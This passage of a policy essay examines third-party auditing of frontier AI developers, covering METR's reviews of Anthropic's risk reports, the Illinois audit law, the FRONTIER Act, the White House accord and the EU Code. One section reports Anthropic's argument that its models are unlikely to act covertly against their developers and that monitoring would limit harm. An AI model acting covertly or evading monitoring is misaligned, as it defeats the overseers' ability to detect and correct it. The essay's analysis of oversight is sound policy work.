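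Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just checking the developer's. The developer could correct factual errors but should not have undue influence over the conclusions. The public might see a report redacted to keep some findings from competitors, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, received the full one.

Audits can differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

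| Level | What the auditor must be able to do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and a suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
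| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust while assessing the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The level indicates how confident readers can be in the findings, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The levels are useful because they show a report's limits. PIP's patients might have understood from a label such as AAL-1 how little TÜV Rheinland's approval could rule out. But the levels are less informative about whether the auditor can keep its access. A developer could allow a thorough AAL-2 audit one year and refuse the next one because it disliked the result. To prevent this, a scheme would need to fix the terms of access for several audits at a time or give auditors a legal right to access.

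### The developers' reasons for limiting access

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. It treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work and lets the developer decide much of its timing and depth. Assessors can confirm the developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says broader auditing and regulatory compliance are outside its scope, so its proposals are not a direct alternative to those of Brundage and colleagues.

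The two proposals differ most on access. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and developers to protect training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Before receiving any privileged access, assessors must show they can handle it securely, with strict rules on data and effective access controls.

Developers have good security reasons to limit auditors' access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and a small non-profit auditor may not be able to defend its copy against a foreign intelligence service. A detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. Assessors may also need to test a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a leak of that version could be especially harmful.

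These reasons apply less well to other evidence. The minutes of the meeting that approved a release would seldom help anyone build a weapon, but they might embarrass the company. It also matters who decides what is necessary. The Forum accepts that repeating a test may require an almost identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, and that developers often struggle to provide these. An auditor can't always know in advance which document will matter, as the PIP invoices showed.

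The Forum also allows employees to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that built and tested the safeguards. These employees may find serious problems, but ISO/IEC would count their work as first-party, so it could not replace an outside audit however honest they were.

On-site access addresses many of the security concerns, since the auditor can examine sensitive material without taking a copy away. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted it. But auditors who work in the developer's offices every day may come to see things as its employees do, so it might be worth rotating them.

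### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

The best recent example of an assessor working under these conditions involves Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In its section on misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers did not intend, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the harm if they tried.

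On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version gave them more information than the public had, but it was still Anthropic's account of its own evidence. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the review seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

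Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is less reassuring than simple agreement because the next model will probably be more capable, which will weaken the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

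The public version left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have discovered the mistake without METR.

METR worked under poor terms, because Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology after feedback from Anthropic, but report that they changed none of their conclusions.

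Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic promised better terms for future work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

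### More access and more redactions

In November, METR published a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic again had the right to redact non-public information, and this time it used that right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

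METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they knew roughly how much had been left out.

The same study produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave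 a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

The public statement was probably accurate as a best guess, but it implied a more comfortable margin than the private one did. An auditor that checked only whether the published sentence was true might have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

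Anthropic redacted nothing from a review it could veto, then redacted a great deal from a study with better access, most likely because METR saw more secrets the second time. Deeper access gives an auditor better grounds for its conclusions, but it can also leave readers with less of the evidence behind them. A developer that wanted to seem open could exploit this by showing an auditor everything and letting it publish almost nothing except a verdict.

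In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why this would be a loss. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. When evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and developers find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but a redaction made to protect a trade secret has the same effect on outside scientists as one made to hide a mistake.

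### Candour from an assessor that depends on access

METR's record is encouraging. An earlier review had also criticised Anthropic, over a February report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see its view before Anthropic made changes. Anthropic gave METR much more access a few months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

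METR published serious criticism even though it could have been vetoed. This counts against the strongest form of the worry, that an assessor who depends on a developer for access can't criticise that developer in public.

But in all three of these 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. METR may be right, but this means that none of the reviews tested what would happen if it found a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic can accept criticism of its reasoning without losing much, while such a finding could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

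The public also sees only the reviews that developers allow to be published. If another developer had vetoed a harsher review under similar terms, the public might never know it had existed. A right to disclose redactions helps only if it also covers reports that the developer blocks completely.

METR and Anthropic are also unusual. METR takes no money from developers, so the case is weak evidence about assessors that need both access and fees. Anthropic had publicly committed itself to outside assessment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that by late October it had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator. Removing a well-known critic then would have been embarrassing. A developer whose safety work gets less public attention might behave differently, as might Anthropic itself in a few years.

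Nobody has repeated METR's work with the same access, so there is no way to tell what METR left out or softened. An audit scheme could adapt Gujarat's back-checks by occasionally giving a second team the same documents and amount of time. This team would have different funders and no hope of future work from the developer. Each team would write its conclusions before seeing the other's, and a supervisor with access to the unredacted versions would compare them.

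## Testing current AI audit rules against these requirements

Lawmakers and companies produced several audit rules for frontier developers in 2026, but few provide for anyone to repeat an auditor's work. Illinois will require yearly audits, a bill in Congress would add government-licensed assessors, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of the year. Under all three, the developer picks its own auditor.

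### Illinois and its yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the third state to put safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The other two states only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

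The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out the audit rules in detail, and the law firms describe the same main rules. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

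The ban on financial interests is useful but narrow. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI. The wording also doesn't clearly stop one frontier developer from auditing another, since a competitor may have no stake in the company it audits. A court might decide that a competitor isn't "independent", but a rule modelled on the UK's non-use rule would clearly exclude it. It is also unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest, and the audit rules don't mention other services.

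McDermott says the audit tests compliance with the Illinois law, and the amendment refers to the requirements of the section on frameworks. That section requires a developer to write a framework, follow it, review it yearly and publish a report on each new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore fail a developer for reasons other than breaking its own framework. But the section mostly requires the developer to describe how it approaches matters such as risk thresholds, so a developer with a very permissive threshold could comply.

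Under these audit rules, nobody licenses the auditors or inspects their work. The auditor's report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. This information could help an outsider spot a poor audit, but it doesn't give anyone the power to remove the auditor.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The amendment gives the state's emergency agency and attorney general the same redacted copy, so officials might not see what the developer removed. The developer receives the report before anyone else, which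 gives it a chance to argue over a draft in private.

### The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, separates compliance audits from adequacy assessments. Section 4(c) requires a yearly compliance audit of every "large" frontier developer, one with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related spending over the previous three years. Section 5 adds an adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), but only for "very large" developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period.

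The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model. Its rules on financial interests and fees are nearly identical, as is the duty to publish a redacted report within 30 days. But the audit is narrower than the one in Illinois because the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with its own framework.

The bill partly makes up for this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A developer could not leave a required subject out of its framework. The government might also be able to reject a weak threshold, depending on how it wrote those requirements.

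The text is unclear about whether officials would see the full compliance report. One paragraph gives them a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the responsible official an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. The second paragraph seems to give that official the full report, but the drafters should say so explicitly.

### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

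Under section 5 of the bill, an IVO would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could grant one only after finding that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Regulations would require IVOs to report their funding sources and review the independence of their own staff and leaders.

This requirement is broader than a ban on owning shares in the audited company. It would almost certainly exclude a rival developer, and perhaps an assessor in which a rival had invested. Fees are harder to deal with. An IVO's obvious clients are the very large developers, which are the AI industry. If independence meant taking none of the industry's money, somebody else would have to pay for the assessments. If it allowed ordinary fees, an IVO could earn its whole income from three developers and keep its licence.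 A cap on income from any one client would not help much, because an IVO with three clients must get at least a third of its income from one of them.

Section 5 has no fee rule of its own. The ban on result-dependent payments appears in section 4(c) and covers the compliance auditor. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest regulations would probably extend the ban to IVOs, but repeating it in section 5 would be safer.

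The developer would not write the standard for this assessment. The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own tests and measures, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate.

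Weighing benefits against risks could justify a lot of danger. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the benefits were $150 billion, it would fail with the same safeguards. The developer will usually know most about the expected benefits and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit.

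An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's October review before anyone outside saw it. Simultaneous delivery prevents a developer from withholding the finished report, though the developer could still lobby its assessor during the assessment. The report must also describe any important limits on what the IVO could see. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions if they think the public version leaves out too much.

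The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Of the arrangements discussed here, this is the closest to Gujarat's back-checks, although those were random and these would be at the official's discretion. The bill also lets the Under Secretary require the developer to "obtain" the extra assessment, so the developer may be able to choose the second assessor as well as the first.

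### Losing a licence and avoiding a lawsuit

The bill's strongest pressure on an IVO comes from the rules on revoking its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer ignored that advice. Staying silent about a problem would therefore put the IVO's whole business at risk.

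In the earlier example of an auditor with three clients, leniency was profitable until the chance of exposure reached 40%, provided the other two clients didn't mind it. If exposure led to revocation, the auditor would lose all three clients even if they didn't mind, so leniency would stop being profitable at about 13%. Revocation wouldn't require a catastrophe, since an extra assessment could show that the safeguards were inadequate.

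An official might be reluctant to revoke an IVO's licence if there were only two or three IVOs, because doing so could leave a developer without an assessor. The bill would be more credible if it also allowed fines on IVOs or a temporary ban on new clients. It forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything important in their reports, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers.

The bill would also give licensed IVOs near-total immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the IVO. Under the bill, an IVO that followed the rules cannot have committed wilful misconduct. An IVO that later lost its licence would keep its immunity, because immunity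 depends on whether it was licensed when it did the assessment.

Some immunity can reasonably be defended, because without it few organisations might agree to assess the most dangerous models, and a small firm could pay only a fraction of the damages anyway. But the evidence that liability makes US auditors more willing to give warnings is a reason not to remove almost all of it. A cap on damages would keep some of that pressure and give insurers a reason to check how carefully an IVO works, which they will not have if nobody can sue it.

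### What would follow from an IVO's report

Truthful audits reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, so it matters how the government could respond to an unfavorable report. If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

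For less urgent problems, the developer must state what it has done or will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO gives an opinion on whether that is enough. Section 5 does not itself require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

The bill's supporters should want to change when the duty to hire an IVO begins. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on the work. The duty would therefore never take effect if no applicant qualified, and it would be delayed if the Under Secretary were slow to approve one. The compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law regardless.

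Congress does not appear close to passing the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July and was still in committee in early September. At the end of that month, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

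If the bill passed, it would override the Illinois audit. Trahan's office says the clause on state laws is aimed at the frontier-safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois. For the very large developers, the bill would replace the Illinois compliance audit with a similar one plus an adequacy assessment. Other large developers would get only the somewhat narrower compliance audit.

### The White House accord

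The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now listed as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment;
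- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

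The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards it will presumably audit against. This might help if the companies asked their auditors to comment on the drafts, but an auditor that helped write the standards would later be assessing its own work. The standards are also internal, so each company could set them at a level it already meets.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is fair. A company could keep the accord's promise by hiring a specialist for six months or by buying a short report from the firm that designed its controls.

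The board committee is the most promising part of the accord. It oversees the auditor and receives the auditor's findings, but unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee, it cannot hire or dismiss the auditor under the terms Mascellino describes. Those terms also do not mention publishing the auditor's report.

It is not yet clear whom the six companies will hire, or on what terms. OpenAI and Anthropic might count the assessors they already work with as their external auditors, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". METR takes no payment from developers, while Apollo charges a market price, so external auditors under the accord could have quite different financial relationships with the developers they assess.

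Nothing in the accord forces a company to keep its promise. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the audits have no completion deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Publicity may still have some effect, because a company that has hired no auditor by January will be easy to identify, although it will be harder to tell which companies have hired a lenient one.

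### The EU Code and some looser proposals

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, the Code's term for four large-scale dangers. The developer appoints the evaluators, who need relevant expertise and adequate security. It can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

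This exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to help the field grow. In addition, the evaluators test models and do not audit the company.

The evaluators' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office along with the developer's account of the risks, while the public may get only a summary. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. That power comes closer to a public body assigning the auditor than anything in the accord or the Illinois law, though the Commission does not have to use it routinely.

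Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences, the supply of evaluators could grow faster, but the government could not remove a bad evaluator by revoking its licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has promised to make more precise. The government ratings and lottery that Anthropic suggested in June would not require licences, so they are compatible with the bill. But under a law with no licences, ratings or lottery, a developer could choose any evaluator it liked.

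California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. As first drafted in 2025, it gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor instead. Protecting the developer seems worse for audit quality, because a certificate is then worth money even if no customer believes it, and developers will hire the certifier most likely to grant one.

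Connecticut is piloting independent verification on a smaller scale. The pilot's effect on verifiers will depend heavily on how much weight courts give verification. If a judge treats it only as one piece of evidence that a developer took reasonable care, the victim's lawyers can attack a lenient verifier, and a careful developer has some reason to avoid one. If verification creates a strong presumption in the developer's favour, the pilot could have the same problem as SB 813.

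### The five checks compared

The table covers the arrangements that apply most directly to frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its two reviews differ on almost every check.

| Arrangement | Who may audit | Against what standard | Who chooses and pays | Who supervises the auditor | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The state's requirements, including the developer's own framework | The developer, with no result-dependent fee | Nobody under the audit rules | Broad access; the developer publishes a redacted report |
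| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | As in Illinois | The developer's framework, which must meet government minimums | The developer, with no result-dependent fee | Nobody under the audit rules | Broad access; the developer publishes a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | A licensed IVO that is independent of the AI industry | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, using approved methods | The developer chooses; section 5 has no fee rule | The Under Secretary, who can order extra assessments and must revoke licences in some cases | Broad access; reports reach government and developer together; the public gets a redacted copy |
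| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator, not defined further | Whether the company's controls work | The company | Nobody | Findings go to a board committee |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent, qualified evaluators, if the developer can find them | Tests of the Code's systemic risks, with the developer's criteria for acceptable risk | The developer | No licensing; the AI Office oversees the developer | Results go to the AI Office; the public may see a summary |

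The "Who chooses and pays" column varies least. Drafters have limited who may be an auditor more than they have limited what a developer can do to an auditor it dislikes. None of these arrangements guarantees an auditor a second year of work after a critical report.

### A developer that loosens its framework

The test case is a developer with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years. As in the earlier example, its new model succeeds in 26% of trials of a dangerous biological task, and its framework requires extra safeguards once that rate reaches 20%. On 1 March, the developer raises the threshold to 35% with its board's approval. It releases the model without the extra safeguards on 10 March, and an auditor arrives in September. This section applies each regime to the case as if that regime were fully in force and the others did not exist.

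Illinois's rules cover the developer because its revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The developer must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days, which gives it until 31 March. The model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the public learns why the developer changed the threshold. In September the auditor compares the release with the framework in force on 10 March and finds that the developer complied.

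The Illinois auditor could still find a problem in two ways. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so it could report that managers got the board to approve the change in an afternoon. It also has access to internal records. If the developer's published justification is that the trials were easier than the real task, but emails show that managers only wanted to meet a launch date, the justification may be a materially misleading statement, though a developer that gave an honest but weak reason would pass.

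The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would probably give the same result. The developer would have to publish the same justification within the same 30 days, but the audit covers only compliance with the framework, so the auditor might not consider whether the justification was honest. The government's minimum requirements could change the outcome if they limited how far a developer may loosen a threshold or barred it from applying a new threshold to a model it had already tested.

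The developer also qualifies as very large, because its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion. Its IVO would therefore have to consider whether releasing a 26% model without the extra safeguards was acceptable, whatever the framework required. The IVO would not have to wait for its next regular report. If it decided on 20 March that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Under Secretary and the developer by 27 March. The developer would then have until 3 April to tell the IVO what it would do, and the IVO would give its opinion within another week. The Under Secretary should have the developer's response and the IVO's opinion by 17 April, less than six weeks after the release.

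This is the only regime likely to catch the change itself, but it could still fail in several ways. The developer may have chosen an IVO whose approved methods treat 26% as tolerable. The IVO may accept a generous forecast of the model's benefits. The developer could refuse to restore the safeguards, and the Under Secretary might have no power to compel it unless the regulations required it to restore them or the risk was imminent. The publication rule covers the regular reports but not the supplementary ones, so the public might not hear of the dispute until the next regular report.

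The result also depends on the developer's size. If the developer had $4.9 billion in revenue instead of $6 billion, it would not count as a very large developer, and nobody would have to assess whether its safeguards were adequate. A young company that spends $12 billion on AI before it has many customers could have an equally dangerous model. Requiring either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, would close this gap.

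Under the accord, the auditor would check whether the company's controls work. The control now applies at 35% and works. An auditor with a broad enough contract could tell the board committee that the company had moved the threshold to suit the model, but the committee's colleagues on the board have just approved the change. If the auditor said nothing, or the committee ignored the warning, the public would probably never know.

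A developer that had signed the EU Code would have to record how and why it changed its framework and share the new version with the AI Office. An external evaluator might independently find that the model succeeds in about 26% of trials, which would at least stop the developer from understating the figure. The AI Office could then ask why 35% is acceptable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block the model only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent, which would be hard with a 26% success rate in a laboratory test.

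### Why let developers choose?

Supporters of these arrangements have practical reasons for leaving the choice to developers, including speed. The companies that signed the accord in late September could have auditors in place about three months later. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write the licensing rules. The Under Secretary would then process applications, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first assessment might come two years after the bill became law, by which time developers would have released several generations of models.

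Expertise is another argument for letting developers choose their auditors. A developer knows whether its next model poses more worrying risks in biology or cyberattacks, and can look for an auditor with the right specialists. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance firms know how to examine governance and internal controls, and that neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. A lottery might send a governance specialist to a company whose main problem is a model that can break into computer systems. But a lottery can draw from separate lists for separate subjects, and the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract the parts it can't do well.

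Auditors are also scarce, so who formally chooses them may matter little for now. Supporters might add that developers must trust auditors with valuable secrets, and that an official who assigns auditors could use them against a company the government dislikes. Both worries are reasonable, but letting developers object to an auditor on stated grounds, such as weak security, would largely address them.

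These reasons are strongest when a developer first hires an auditor. They are much weaker when the developer wants to drop the auditor after a critical report, because by then the auditor knows the company's systems and replacing it would waste time and scarce expertise. A law could let the developer choose an auditor from a list, then fix the appointment for three years and require the supervisor's consent for early dismissal. If there were enough auditors, a ban on renewing the contract would also remove the pressure on the auditor that returns as renewal approaches.
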